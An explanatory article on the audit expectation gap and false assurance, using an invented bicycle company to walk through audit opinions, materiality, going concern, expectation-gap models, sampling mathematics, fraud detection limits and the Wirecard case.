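# The audit expectation gap and false assurance from limited-scope attestation

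## What an auditor's opinion claims

An audit of financial statements is an independent accountant's examination of a company's accounts. It ends in a short written opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture of the company's finances, and the company publishes that opinion alongside them. Many people wrongly take the opinion as a promise that the auditor has found all the fraud there was, or that the company is sound. The audit expectation gap is the difference between what people expect of auditors and what auditors do or claim to do, though definitions vary in the details. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international auditing standards, consulted on possible ways to narrow the gap in a discussion paper, *Fraud and Going Concern in an Audit of Financial Statements*.

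False assurance is the confidence a reader takes from a report beyond what the work behind it supports. Audits and narrower checks both produce it, and the same worry now applies to the tests that outside organisations run on AI models.

### Who prepares, who audits, who relies, who pays

The examples use an invented company, Tarn Bicycles, which is listed on a stock exchange, sells £80 million of bicycles a year and earns a profit of £4 million. Its managers prepare the financial statements under the board's oversight. These consist of a balance sheet at 31 December, statements of income, changes in equity and cash flows for the year, and a long set of notes. An audit firm, Pell & Croft, examines the statements and reports on them. The report is read by the shareholders, the bank that has lent Tarn £12 million, and perhaps the supplier who ships it aluminium tubing on sixty days' credit.

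This is a typical attestation, an independent practitioner's report on a statement or subject for which someone else is responsible. It has three parties. Tarn's management is the responsible party, Pell & Croft is the practitioner, and the shareholders, the bank and the supplier are the intended users. The audit should raise the users' confidence in the accounts.

*International Standard on Auditing 200* (ISA 200), which the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) publishes for the IAASB, sets out the basic rules. Before an audit can start, Tarn's managers must accept responsibility for the accounts and for internal control, meaning the company's own checks against mistakes and theft. They must also give the auditors all the relevant information they know of and unrestricted access to staff. The audit doesn't relieve them of these duties, so they remain responsible if the accounts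 are wrong.

Tarn also pays the auditors' fee, and the directors whose figures are under examination usually have a large say in choosing the firm, even where shareholders formally vote on the appointment. The bank pays nothing and has no contract with the auditors. Pell & Croft normally address their report to the shareholders or the board, not to the bank. Because this arrangement could bias auditors, the profession's code of ethics requires them to be independent in their own minds and to look independent to others.

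### The opinion, phrase by phrase

Suppose Pell & Croft finish their work on the 2026 accounts in March 2027 and have no objection to raise. IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 700 (Revised)*, the standard on the form of the report, leaves them little freedom over the first section, which must carry the heading "Opinion". For Tarn it would run roughly as follows:

> In our opinion, the accompanying financial statements give a true and fair view of Tarn's finances at 31 December 2026, and of its results and cash flows for that year, under International Financial Reporting Standards.

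Auditors call this an unmodified opinion; "unqualified" and "clean" mean the same thing. The report then gives the basis for the opinion, the key audit matters (the most significant matters in that year's audit, which auditors of listed companies must describe), the responsibilities of managers and of auditors, the name of the partner in charge, a signature and a date. Several of the phrases that readers misunderstand are in these later sections.

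"In our opinion" means that a professional has formed a judgement from evidence. Judgement is needed because accounts are full of estimates. Tarn, for example, has to estimate how many of the bicycles it sold will come back under warranty. One sensible person might put the cost at £1.1 million and another at £1.6 million, and further checking cannot settle which is right because the repairs have not happened yet. If the auditors conclude that the accounts contain a material misstatement, or cannot get enough evidence to tell, they must modify the opinion. A qualified opinion means that the accounts are fair apart from a stated problem, an adverse opinion means that they are not fair, and a disclaimer means that the auditors cannot give an opinion.

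IFAC treats the phrases "true and fair view" and "present fairly, in all material respects" as equivalent, and local law or custom determines which one auditors use. With either phrase, the opinion concerns how well Tarn has applied a particular set of rules, here the international accounting standards. The difference that matters to a lay reader is that the "true and fair" opinion sentence omits the word "material", which appears only further down the report.

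A misstatement is a difference between what the accounts show and what the accounting rules require, such as a wrong amount, a wrong label or a missing note. It is material if one could reasonably expect it, alone or together with others, to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. Suppose Pell & Croft judge that for Tarn nothing below about £200,000 is likely to matter. If a storeman takes £30,000 worth of gears over the year, the amount falls below that threshold. If a sales director books £2 million of bicycles that nobody ordered, the amount is far above it and equals half the year's profit. Auditors also consider the nature of a misstatement, so size alone does not determine whether it is material. The international rules on the audit report do not require Pell & Croft to disclose the threshold, and the bank may never learn whether it was £200,000 or £400,000.

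"Reasonable assurance" is the high but not absolute level of confidence that auditors aim for. They gather evidence until audit risk, the risk of giving a clean opinion on materially wrong accounts, is acceptably low. IFAC attaches no percentage to "acceptably low" or "high". It treats the assessment of risk as a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement, though some auditors use a formula to help them plan. The current Australian standard, AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 200* (2025), still has the same definitions of reasonable assurance and materiality as the international standard that took effect at the end of 2009.

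Audit risk never reaches zero, because every audit has inherent limitations, which are reasons why even a properly done audit can miss a material misstatement. Some figures in accounts, such as Tarn's warranty estimate, depend on judgement. Auditors' methods are also limited. Pell & Croft see what Tarn shows them, have no power to search the premises, and are not experts in forged documents. If the sales director and a friendly customer agree on a false delivery note, the auditors may well accept it. Time and money are limited too, and the bank needs the report on the 2026 accounts soon enough to use it, so auditors test samples and put most of their effort where they expect trouble.

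IFAC says that a material misstatement discovered later does not by itself show that the auditors broke the standards, but that auditors may not use the inherent limitations of an audit as an excuse for settling for weak evidence. Whether they did a proper job depends on the procedures they carried out, the evidence they obtained and whether their report suited that evidence. The record of all this is mostly in the audit firm's own files, which Tarn's shareholders do not see. If the invented orders surface in 2028, the shareholders cannot tell from the clean opinion of 2027 whether Pell & Croft were careless or unlucky. Much of the dispute over the expectation gap takes place without this information.

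In the phrase "whether due to fraud or error", the difference between fraud and error is intent. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), a copy of the recently revised international fraud standard, defines fraud as deliberate deception by managers, employees or outsiders to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. Auditors look for two forms of it, false accounts and stolen assets. They must seek reasonable assurance against material misstatement from fraud just as they do for honest mistakes, so an auditor who claims that finding fraud is no part of the job is wrong. But this duty covers only fraud that makes the accounts materially wrong, and Tarn's managers and board have the main responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud. The circumstances of a fraud affect whether it is material. If the £30,000 had gone to the chief executive,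 Pell & Croft might treat it as much more serious than the storeman's thefts. Auditors are also more likely to miss fraud than error, especially when senior managers commit it.

Auditors have to disclose that last point, but not necessarily in the body of the report. Under IFAC's reporting standard, the body must include the sentence explaining that reasonable assurance is not a guarantee. However, Pell & Croft may move the sentence explaining that fraud is harder to detect than error, along with the rest of the detailed description of their work, to an appendix. Where national rules expressly allow, they may instead put it on the website of a suitable authority and link to it in the report. A shareholder who reads Tarn's report from the title to the signature may therefore never see it.

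### Going concern

Accountants normally prepare accounts on the assumption that the company will stay in business for the foreseeable future. Tarn's paint shop is worth a lot to a firm that will keep painting frames but very little to a liquidator. Managers must abandon this going concern basis only if they intend to liquidate the company or stop trading, or have no realistic alternative to doing so.

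The auditors must decide whether the managers were right to use the going concern basis, and whether there is a material uncertainty, meaning events or conditions that may cast significant doubt on the company's ability to carry on. One such condition might be that Tarn's £12 million loan falls due in September 2027 and the bank has not yet agreed to renew it.

| What Pell & Croft conclude | Their opinion |
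|---|---|
| No material uncertainty: refinancing is well in hand | Unmodified |
| Material uncertainty, and Tarn's notes disclose it adequately | Unmodified, with a separate section drawing attention to the uncertainty |
| Material uncertainty, and the notes do not disclose it adequately | Qualified or adverse |
| Tarn has no realistic alternative to closing, yet the accounts assume that it will carry on | Adverse |

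It surprises people that a company that may be insolvent within months can receive a clean opinion. This is possible because the opinion is about whether the accounts fairly disclose that risk.

The first row will soon change. At present, auditors who see no material uncertainty need not include a separate section on going concern, and readers can mistake its absence for assurance. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (2025), another copy of an international text, requires a section headed "Going Concern" even in these cases. In it, auditors must state that they have identified no material uncertainty, that their conclusions rest on evidence up to the date of the report, and that these conclusions do not guarantee that the company will continue. The requirement applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15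 December 2026, so it will first affect Tarn's 2027 accounts and the auditors' report on them in early 2028.

### What the opinion leaves out

The auditors at Pell & Croft have not vouched for every figure, and they may even know that some are wrong. When auditors form their opinion, they add up the errors they found that managers have not corrected. If the total is immaterial, the opinion stays clean. Auditors also do not give separate opinions on individual items, including the key audit matters they describe at length.

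A clean opinion does not clear anyone of fraud either. Auditors may identify or suspect fraud, but according to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, they do not legally determine whether it occurred. Tarn's storeman can keep stealing gears through several clean opinions, and a well-hidden fraud by senior management can also continue.

IFAC states that the opinion gives no assurance that managers have run the company efficiently or effectively. Tarn could overpay for tubing, lose its best designer and launch an electric bicycle that sells badly, and still get a clean opinion every year so long as the accounts record the losses properly. The opinion also does not cover internal control unless local law requires it to. Pell & Croft study Tarn's controls to plan their own tests.

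The auditor's opinion also doesn't cover the company's future viability. Under the revised going concern standard, auditors must ask managers to look ahead at least twelve months from the day the accounts are approved, which is a short horizon for a shareholder saving for retirement. The managers make the forecast, and the auditors evaluate its method, assumptions and data.

### Less than an audit

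The scope of a report is the subject, version, period, tests and access it covers. Tarn's audit covers one company's financial statements and notes for one year. Tarn can also buy work with a narrower scope, and the rules for such work are in a separate volume of IAASB's *2025 Handbook of International Quality Management, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance* (2025).

Tarn might ask for a review of its half-year figures. A review gives limited assurance. The auditors do much less work than in an audit, mainly asking managers questions and looking for figures that seem unusual. They usually state their conclusion in the negative, saying that nothing came to their attention that suggests a problem.

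Agreed-upon procedures give no assurance at all. The bank might want Pell & Croft to count the bicycles in one warehouse on 30 June and compare the count with Tarn's stock records. Pell & Croft would report that it counted 4,112 bicycles and that the records showed 4,120, and leave the bank to draw its own conclusion.

Someone who signs a certificate vouches for a fact or for a pass in a fixed test, for example that a scale is accurate to a gram or that a lift passed its inspection on 4 March. If the fact is false, the certificate is simply wrong. An audit opinion can turn out to be mistaken even though the auditors reached it properly, and people who speak of Tarn's "certified accounts" overlook that possibility.

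## How the gap arose and how it has been divided into parts

A shareholder in Tarn Bicycles who expects Pell & Croft to catch thieves is asking for a service that auditors once offered. The owners of many Victorian companies rarely saw the business and wanted someone to check on the clerks who handled its cash. Lawrence Dicksee's *Auditing* (1892), a standard British manual, listed detecting fraud as the first aim of an audit, followed by detecting technical errors and errors of principle.

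Four years later the English Court of Appeal had to decide how thoroughly auditors must check a company's figures. The manager of the Kingston Cotton Mill Company had overstated its stocks of cotton and yarn for several years, so the company showed profits it had not earned and paid dividends out of them. The auditors did not check the stock but took the figure from a certificate the manager signed. If they had added purchases to the opening stock and subtracted sales, they would have seen that the closing figure needed explaining. The court still held that they had done their duty. Lord Justice Lopes called the auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". An auditor had to use reasonable skill and care, but could trust the company's established staff unless something aroused suspicion.

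Over the next half-century, finding fraud became a less important aim of the audit. Robert Montgomery, whose American textbook followed Dicksee's, wrote in 1912 that finding fraud and error had become a minor object of the audit, and that the main one was now to establish a company's real financial condition and earnings. Large companies also had too many transactions to check them all, so auditors tested samples, a method that works well for judging whether a total is about right but poorly for catching one dishonest cashier. In the late 1940s British company law replaced the phrase "true and correct view" with "true and fair view". By then American professional guidance held that an ordinary audit was not designed to uncover embezzlement and that nobody should rely on one to do so. Standard-setters have since withdrawn part of that disclaimer, which is why Pell & Croft must now seek reasonable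 assurance against material fraud.

Accountants made this change mostly in their own textbooks and guidance, which few shareholders read, and the public went on expecting the older service. David Tweedie, a British accountant, wrote in 1987 that people wanted a burglar alarm against fraud, a radar station to warn of insolvency and a safety net of general reassurance about a company's finances. Pierce and Kilcommins (1997), in *The Impact of Undergraduate Auditing Modules on the Audit Expectations Gap*, cite his list as evidence that people misunderstand the basics of an audit. Fraud is still the most common point of disagreement. Quick (2020), in *The audit expectation gap*, reviewed literature that included 88 relevant articles and found that fraud was the gap researchers identified most often.

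### Three definitions

Carl Liggio, general counsel of the audit firm Arthur Young, introduced the phrase "expectation gap" in 1974, as criticism of auditors and lawsuits against them were increasing. He defined the gap as the difference between the level of performance that accountants expect and the level that users of the accounts expect. *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), a report from the international accountancy body ACCA, traces the idea to an article by Liggio.

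Liggio's definition compares what auditors expect with what users expect, and ignores what auditors do. Suppose Pell & Croft and Tarn's bank both believe that auditors should attend the year-end stock count, and Pell & Croft don't turn up. The bank has good reason to complain, but its expectations match the auditors', so by this definition there is no gap.

The Cohen Commission, which the American accountancy profession set up to examine auditors' responsibilities, reported in 1978. It asked whether there was a gap between what the public expects or needs and what auditors can and should reasonably expect to accomplish. Unlike Liggio's definition, this allowed for the possibility that a shareholder might want something no auditor could deliver. The commission concluded that a gap existed and that users of accounts were not mainly responsible for it. But its definition also does not cover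 the skipped stock count, because it compares the public's expectations and needs with what auditors could accomplish, whether or not they do it.

According to *Audit expectation gap* (Deepal and Jayamaha, 2022), Brenda Porter, an accounting academic in New Zealand, considered both definitions too narrow. She set out her alternative in her doctoral thesis (Porter, 1990) and in a 1993 journal article. She compared what society expects of auditors with how well society thinks they perform, and called the difference the "audit expectation-performance gap". Under her definition, the skipped stock count does widen the gap if somebody hears of it.

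### Porter's three parts

Porter's model can be pictured as a line with four points. The left end is the performance that the public believes auditors deliver. The second point is the duties that auditors already have under the law and their professional standards, and the third is the duties that people could reasonably expect of them. The right end is everything that society expects of auditors. The total gap is the distance between the ends, and the two middle points divide it into three parts.

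Deficient performance is the part of the gap where auditors have an existing duty and the public thinks they perform it badly. Deficient standards is the part where auditors could reasonably be expected to do something but no rule requires it. Unreasonable expectations make up the rest. Porter counted a duty as reasonable if its benefits would justify its cost. Academic writers often combine the first two parts under the name "performance gap", a term that ACCA later used for something narrower.

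To measure the parts, Porter surveyed auditors, people who work with accounts and members of the public in New Zealand in 1989. She gave them a list of 30 suggested duties and asked three things about each: whether auditors already had this duty, how well they carried it out if so, and whether they ought to have it. She then sorted the duties in steps:

1. If the law or the standards already required a duty and enough people thought auditors did it poorly, it went under deficient performance.
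2. If nothing required the duty but people wanted it and it passed the cost test, it went under deficient standards.
3. If people wanted the duty and it failed the cost test, it went under unreasonable expectations.

Finally, she weighted each duty by how many people's expectations auditors were failing to meet, and added up the weights in each part.

Pierce and Kilcommins report that deficient standards made up 50% of the gap, unreasonable expectations 34% and deficient performance 16%. About two-thirds of the gap therefore came from the standards or auditors' work, and about a third from the public expecting too much.

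Porter repeated the survey in New Zealand in 1999 and also carried it out in the United Kingdom. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS) published the comparison as *Audit expectation – performance gap in the UK in 1999*. Porter, Ó hÓgartaigh and Baskerville (2012) extended the comparison to 2008 for both countries in *Audit expectation-performance gap revisited*.

The 1989 percentages depend on the list of duties. If Porter had added ten unreasonable duties to her 30, the share of the gap attributed to unreasonable expectations would have grown. Adding ten reasonable duties that standards did not yet require would have increased the share attributed to deficient standards. The cost test also involves a judgement about who bears the cost and who gains. Her figures are better evidence that all three parts exist, and of which duties fall into each, than of their exact sizes.

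Porter's model also leaves out the accounting rules. Deepal and Jayamaha report this criticism from a 2021 paper by Astolfi and add that modern international accounting standards have made accounts more complicated and subjective. For example, if the rules allow Tarn's warranty estimate to be either £1.1 million or £1.6 million and Tarn picks the lower figure, a shareholder who later feels misled may blame the auditors for a choice the rules allowed.

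### Where ignorance fits

People who want auditors to do more may not know what auditors already do. Porter's model has no separate category for this misunderstanding, so in their study Pierce and Kilcommins replaced the duties that people could reasonably expect of auditors with the duties that people believe auditors have. They called the difference between these believed duties and auditors' actual duties the user misunderstanding gap.

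They tested whether teaching narrows the gap. Five groups of business and accounting students at Dublin City University filled in a questionnaire at the start of an academic year (428 responses) and again near its end (390). It mixed true and false statements about the rules that govern auditors, covering their duties, the ethical and legal framework, their liability and the audit report. Students marked how far they agreed with each statement on a five-point scale, and the researchers scored each response from zero to four by its distance from the best answer. Misunderstanding fell significantly on all four subjects among students who had taken an auditing module or course, and the other groups showed no such fall.

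One of the researchers taught the auditing classes. The students were a favourable audience, and those who planned to become chartered accountants knew the rules better from the start. Most shareholders will never take an auditing course. The questionnaire also tested only knowledge of the rules, so a student could score perfectly and still think the rules require too little of auditors.

ACCA built its 2019 scheme around the same kind of misunderstanding. It measures the whole gap from the work that people believe auditors do to the work that they would like auditors to do, and divides it into three:

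- The knowledge gap is the difference between what the public thinks auditors do and what they actually do.
- The performance gap is the difference between what auditors actually do and what standards and regulations require.
- The evolution gap is the difference between what the rules require and what the public wants.

ACCA describes the knowledge gap as new to the literature, but Pierce and Kilcommins had measured something very close to it 22 years earlier.

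The knowledge gap can cancel out the other two parts of ACCA's expectation gap. Suppose Tarn issues 9,000 sales invoices a year. A proper audit would test 60 of them, but Pell & Croft test 45. One shareholder mistakenly believes that the auditors check all 9,000, and she wants them to. Her knowledge gap is 8,955 invoices, the performance gap is 15 and the evolution gap is 8,940. But her overall gap on ACCA's definition is zero, because she thinks she is already getting what she wants.

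She takes false assurance from a clean opinion. If the invented orders come to light and she learns how few invoices the auditors tested, her belief about the number tested drops from 9,000 to 45, and a gap of 8,955 opens although the auditors' work has not changed. This may partly explain ACCA's observation that the expectation gap returns with every new corporate failure. Porter's total behaves similarly because it also starts from what people believe auditors are doing.

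Porter measured deficient performance by asking people how well they thought auditors did their work, whereas ACCA based its performance gap on the findings of audit regulators, who inspect the files of completed audits. The most common problems from 2014 to 2017 concerned accounting estimates, tests of internal control, sampling, audits of groups of companies and recording revenue, and the findings improved over those years in every area except group audits. Inspectors tend to pick riskier audits and large listed companies, so their findings may not represent audits in general. But they read working papers that shareholders never see, and can spot poor work even when no scandal follows.

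The two schemes also treat unreasonable expectations differently. Porter separates reasonable new duties from unreasonable ones by weighing costs against benefits. ACCA puts everything the public wants beyond the present rules into the evolution gap, and leaves regulators, investors, audit firms and the public to argue over which parts to adopt. This avoids having a researcher decide in advance that some wishes are unreasonable, but it doesn't help distinguish cheap reforms from impossible demands.

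### Four duties, sorted twice

The same complaint can call for different action depending on which part of the gap it belongs to. Tarn's shareholders might want four things from Pell & Croft.

| What shareholders want | Porter's scheme | ACCA's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Catch the sales director's £2 million of invented orders | Deficient performance, if people think the auditors did the work badly | Performance gap if the auditors broke the standards, knowledge gap if they followed them |
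| Catch the storeman's £30,000 of stolen gears | Unreasonable expectation, if the extra checks would cost more than they saved | Knowledge gap if shareholders think auditors already do this, evolution gap if they know otherwise and want it |
| State a conclusion on going concern in every report | Deficient standards, until the revised standard takes effect | Evolution gap, until the revised standard takes effect |
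| Refuse to sell consulting services to Tarn | Deficient performance, if people believe that auditors break an existing ban | Knowledge gap, if a ban exists and auditors obey it |

The invented orders are the hardest to classify, and they matter most. Pell & Croft already have a duty to seek reasonable assurance against a fraud of that size. If they accepted sales records that any careful auditor would have questioned, the remedy is inspection, discipline and better training. If they met the standards but were deceived by a forged delivery note, punishing them would achieve little. Shareholders would then need a better explanation of what reasonable assurance means, or regulators could consider whether the standards should be stricter. Without the audit files, both shareholders and the auditors' defenders may put the failure in the wrong category.

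Porter's cost test suggests responding to the storeman's thefts by explaining to shareholders what an audit covers, because auditors who counted every gear leaving the warehouse might well charge Tarn more than the thefts cost it. ACCA's scheme distinguishes shareholders who think auditors already count every gear from those who know they do not and would willingly pay for it. Explanation might satisfy the first group, but the second already understands the audit.

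Explaining the old going-concern rules to shareholders would not have given them the statement they wanted, so standard-setters had to write a new requirement. Once that requirement applies to Tarn's accounts, making the statement becomes an existing duty, and any later complaint will be about how well the auditors carry it out. Because duties move between categories as the rules change, surveys from different decades are hard to compare.

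Consulting is the clearest example of how the two schemes can lead to different remedies. ACCA says that most countries already prohibit audit firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audit, and that ignorance of this may fuel demands for wider restrictions. A survey based on Porter's scheme could record ignorance of the ban as a belief that auditors are breaking their duty. A regulator reading the survey might then step up enforcement against firms that were obeying the law, when publicizing the ban would have answered the complaint.

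### Who decides what an audit is for

If accountants decide which expectations are unreasonable, they can classify many of them that way. Academics have made this criticism since the early 1990s. According to Quick, Christopher Humphrey, Peter Moizer and Stuart Turley distinguished a defensive response to the gap from a constructive one. In the defensive response, the profession teaches the public what auditors do and reassures it. In the constructive one, auditors change their work, for example by taking on wider duties over fraud or becoming more visibly independent of the managers they check. Humphrey, Moizer and Turley also argued that ignorance alone could not explain a gap that had lasted so long.

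In 1992 Prem Sikka and his co-authors argued that the profession was educating the public to narrow the gap on its own terms, while ignoring what other people meant by an audit. In their view, the profession is not a neutral judge of its own duties, since it gains from regulating itself and from keeping those duties limited. They argued that only wider responsibilities would narrow the gap. Some of the same critics objected that in practice directors appoint the auditors and shareholders merely ratify the choice.

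They also had the law in mind. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that auditors do not ordinarily owe a duty of care to investors who rely on a company's published accounts to buy its shares. Critics wrote that the decision left auditors with no incentive to meet social needs. Pierce and Kilcommins advised caution about extending this to Ireland, where no court had yet adopted the restrictive approach. The decision still helps explain the complaint, because Tarn's accounts circulate to people who treat the opinion as protection and may have no claim if it is wrong.

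Michael Power, a British accounting professor, argued more broadly in *The Audit Society* (1997) that nobody can directly observe the assurance an audit produces, so auditors and their regulators tend to judge quality by whether the auditors followed procedures. When a company collapses, people blame the auditors involved and then demand more auditing, and confidence in auditing itself survives. Power argued that societies keep commissioning audits partly because it is unclear what audits achieve. Stating an audit's limits clearly might therefore reduce the trust the profession depends on.

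In 1988 a study from within the profession gave the critics some support. The Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants found that the public knew little about auditors' duties but that most of its expectations were reasonable and achievable. The Institute doubted that education would narrow the gap and told the profession to meet those expectations instead. Someone who does not know the auditing standards can still rightly expect an auditor to notice £2 million of missing sales.

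Pierce and Kilcommins thought that Sikka's argument had some validity but overlooked expectations that really are unreasonable, which Porter had found and which education might reduce. This seems right. No new duty will let auditors guarantee that Tarn survives a price war, and telling people so is not a trick to protect auditors. But Porter's New Zealand results suggest that education alone would not close the gap, since most of it did not come from unreasonable expectations.

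ACCA now accepts part of the charge. It says some in the profession may have used the knowledge gap to resist change by presenting the problem as the public's lack of understanding, and it rejects that reasoning. In its view, people who misunderstand audits can still be right to ask for more from them, and their misunderstanding neither explains nor excuses poor work. ACCA also says that new duties can be discussed before the knowledge gap is closed, though it hopes a better-informed public will help to avoid overregulation. ACCA's concession matters most for cases like the invented orders. If Pell & Croft tested 45 invoices when they should have tested 60, telling shareholders that no audit is perfect does not answer their complaint.

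## How much an audit can detect, and why fraud is harder to find than error

If Pell & Croft test 60 of Tarn's 9,000 sales invoices, their chance of catching the sales director's £2 million of invented orders depends on how they choose the 60 and how well he has hidden the fraud. Auditors can calculate the effect of their choice of sample fairly exactly but can only guess at a forger's skill, so fraud is much harder to plan for than error.

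### The audit risk model

Audit risk, the chance of a wrongly clean opinion, has three components. Trainee accountants learn to multiply them together, and aCOWtancy's *Components of Audit Risk*, a set of notes for an accountancy exam, gives the formula:

> Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a figure would be materially wrong if the company had no checks of its own. It is higher for Tarn's warranty estimate than for its factory rent, which anyone can check against the lease. Control risk is the chance that the company's checks would fail to prevent such a misstatement or catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditors' tests would also miss it.

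These definitions follow *AS 1101*, the audit risk standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. PCAOB calls audit risk a "function" of the other risks but does not specify that they are multiplied.

Inherent risk and control risk depend on the company, so auditors can assess them but not change them. Auditors can lower detection risk by testing more items, using better tests or changing when they test. Suppose Pell & Croft want an audit risk of 5% for Tarn's sales figure, and assess inherent risk and control risk at 50% each. The figure then has a 25% chance of being materially misstated before the audit, so they can accept a detection risk of 20%, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. If Tarn had no working checks, control risk would be 100%, and the auditors would have to reduce detection risk to 10%.

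The result is only as accurate as the three assessments, and one dishonest manager can make two of them wrong. If the sales director can order his staff to book a sale without the usual approval, control risk for his invented orders is 100%, whatever the auditors wrote in their plan. If he also forges the delivery notes, detection risk rises too.

### What a sample of 60 can find

Suppose a company larger than Tarn reports that its customers owe it £100 million. Its auditors decide they could tolerate an overstatement of up to £5 million. They treat the balance as 100 million separate pounds, pick some at random, and check the invoice each one belongs to. An invoice for £500,000 is therefore 100 times as likely to be picked as one for £5,000. HighBond's audit software guide *Monetary unit sampling* describes this method, which auditors also call dollar-unit sampling.

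If £5 million of the £100 million does not exist, each selected pound has a 5% chance of being false. The chance that none of *n* selected pounds is false is 0.95ⁿ, which is close to exp(−0.05*n*). The auditors want a 95% chance of selecting at least one false pound, so the chance of selecting none must fall to 5%. Since exp(−3.0) is about 0.05, this happens when 0.05*n* is about 3.0, so *n* is about 60.

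Auditors use a shortcut that gives the same answer. Ciferi, a website that offers audit calculators, sets it out as the balance times a "reliability factor", divided by the tolerable misstatement. The factor is 3.0 for 95% confidence when the auditors expect no errors:

> Sample size = £100 million × 3.0 ÷ £5 million = 60

For 90% confidence, the factor is 2.31 and the sample falls to 47. Auditors may accept 90% confidence if they have tested the company's controls and found them sound.

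The formula does not include the number of invoices. Sixty selections are enough whether the company sent out 2,000 invoices or two million, as long as the false ones add up to £5 million. The share of invoices tested, such as 60 out of 9,000, is therefore a poor measure of the test's strength, even if it looks absurdly small to a shareholder.

Auditors need a special rule because the usual survey statistics fail when a sample contains no errors. The US National Academies point out that the estimated spread of the errors is then zero. An ordinary margin of error would also be zero, which would wrongly imply that if 60 sampled invoices were clean, all the others must be too. The same problem arises with any run of clean results, including clean tests of an AI model.

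The 95% means that if the balance were overstated by £5 million, 95 samples out of 100 would include at least one false item, not that the auditors are 95% sure the balance is right. A smaller overstatement is more likely to go undetected. The sample also cannot find what the company has left out, because an unrecorded supplier's bill has no pounds in the accounts to select. HighBond therefore recommends the method for data in which overstatements are more likely than understatements.

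The sales director's £2 million is 2.5% of Tarn's £80 million of sales. If Pell & Croft select 60 pounds of sales in this way, they have about a 78% chance of picking at least one of his invented orders. But they judged that a misstatement above about £200,000 might matter to Tarn's shareholders, and 60 selections have only about a 14% chance of hitting one of that size. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 1,200 selections. Auditors therefore do not rely on one sample, but also test the company's controls and compare figures that should move together, such as sales and cash from customers.

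### When the documents are forged

All these calculations assume that auditors recognise a false item when they see one. They usually recognise an honest mistake. If a clerk types £95,000 for a £59,000 order, the customer's order and the delivery note still show £59,000. But someone who invents an order can also forge the paperwork so that every document agrees with the accounts.

In the example of the company with the £100 million balance, if £5 million of the balance is false, the auditors' 60 selections will include three false items on average. If forged documents defeat the auditors' test on 90% of the fraudulent items they select, each of these items has only a 10% chance of revealing the fraud. The chance of missing the fraud is then exp(−3 × 0.1), or about 0.74, so the forgery reduces the chance of detection from about 95% to about 26%.

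| Amount overstated | Chance of detection if the auditors recognise every false item | Chance of detection if forgery works on 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 45% | 6% |
| £2 million | 70% | 11% |
| £5 million | 95% | 26% |
| £10 million | over 99% | 45% |

The auditors would need 600 selections to get back to 95%, and even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the chance of spotting each forgery is independent of the others. One person probably forged all the delivery notes, on the same printer and with the same mistakes, so the auditors can probably recognise either all of them or none. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they can recognise this forger's work at all. Their chance of detection is then about 10% with either 60 or 600 selections. A different kind of test, such as telephoning the customer, would help more than a bigger sample.

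PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, distinguishes sampling risk from nonsampling risk. Sampling risk is the risk that the sample differs from the rest of the balance, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk is everything else that can go wrong, such as choosing an unsuitable test. An earlier version of the standard noted that auditors can test every transaction and still miss a material misstatement.

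Nobody knows how often forgery works on auditors, and the 90% here is only an assumption. But there is good evidence that fraudsters routinely tamper with documents. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for, collected from ACFE members who had investigated them. The fraudster created false paper documents in 39% of cases and altered real ones in 33%. Many also created or altered electronic files. Only 11% of cases involved no concealment.

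Forgery also undermines the plan that Pell & Croft based on the risk model. They assumed a control risk of 50% and a detection risk of 20%. If the sales director can override the controls and his forgeries deceive the auditors nine times out of ten, control risk is 100% and detection risk is about 85%. Their files show an audit risk of 5%, but the true figure is about 43%.

### Collusion, override and false confirmations

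Many of a company's checks work by dividing a job between people. At Tarn, one employee approves a delivery, another sends the invoice and a third records the customer's payment, so nobody can invent a sale alone. If all three agree to cheat, the check fails, and the auditors will find all the signatures they expect.

ACFE found that the median loss was $55,000 for frauds by one person, $125,000 for two people and $324,000 for three or more. The median fraud lasted 12 months before discovery in all three groups. Colluders therefore appear to steal faster than people working alone, but there is no sign that they stay hidden longer. Collusion is not necessarily the reason for the bigger losses, because some large frauds may need several people.

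Managers can get around the checks more easily because they can tell other people to ignore them. A finance director can enter a sale in the accounts on the last day of the year and tell the bookkeeper that the paperwork will follow. IAASB says managers' frauds are the hardest for auditors to detect because of this power over records and controls. It adds in its revised fraud standard that tests which work well against error may not work against fraud. ACFE's figures are consistent with managers' frauds being harder to detect. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months and cost $475,000, while those by ordinary employees lasted 8 months and cost $50,000.

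Auditors can check a dishonest company's claims by asking outsiders. In a confirmation, they ask a bank how much money the company has there, or a customer how much it owes the company. The reply is usually better evidence than the company's own files, as long as it really comes from the bank or customer. A fraudster can supply a false address for the bank, offer to collect the reply, or find someone there who is willing to lie. The IAASB requires auditors to investigate further if they doubt that a document is genuine, but a good forgery may raise no doubts.

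### Wirecard

Wirecard was a payments company near Munich that joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, in 2018. Much of its reported profit came from card payments that outside partners in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines supposedly processed for it in places where it had no licence of its own. Wirecard said a trustee held the money it earned this way in bank accounts on its behalf. EY, one of the world's four largest audit firms, audited Wirecard for about a decade and gave clean opinions on its accounts through 2018.

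Money in a bank ought to be one of the easiest things to audit. There were only a few Wirecard accounts, so EY could ask the banks for every balance without sampling. In June 2020 the *Financial Times* reported that EY had not asked the Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion of the money between 2016 and 2018, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. Similarly, the auditors in the Kingston Cotton Mill case accepted the manager's certificate for the stock.

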